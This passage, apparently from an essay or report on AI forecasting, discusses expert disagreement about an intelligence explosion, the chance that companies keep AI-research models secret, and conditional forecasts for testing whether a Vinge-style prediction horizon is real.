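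Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in the expert panel's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. The same pattern appears across all the panel's questions, most of which aren't about life after an intelligence explosion. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that, on the Millennium Prize Problems, a quarter of the experts gave about 80% and another quarter only about 30%. Disagreement on that scale is ordinary, since it occurs even in mathematics, which humans can still understand.

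Secrecy could create a more practical horizon by hiding an intelligence explosion from outsiders. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected a public release. Outsiders would then lose the test results that their forecasts depend on, though governments could prevent much of this loss by requiring companies to report.

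Forecasters could test the stronger claim with conditional forecasts, such as how much electricity data centres will use, or how many new drugs will reach patients, two years after a company has its first Automated Coder. These forecasts could be checked only after the Automated Coder had arrived. If the errors were no larger than in other two-year forecasts, the supposed horizon would look like ordinary uncertainty. It would look more like what Vinge described if forecasters who had done well until then all failed at once.
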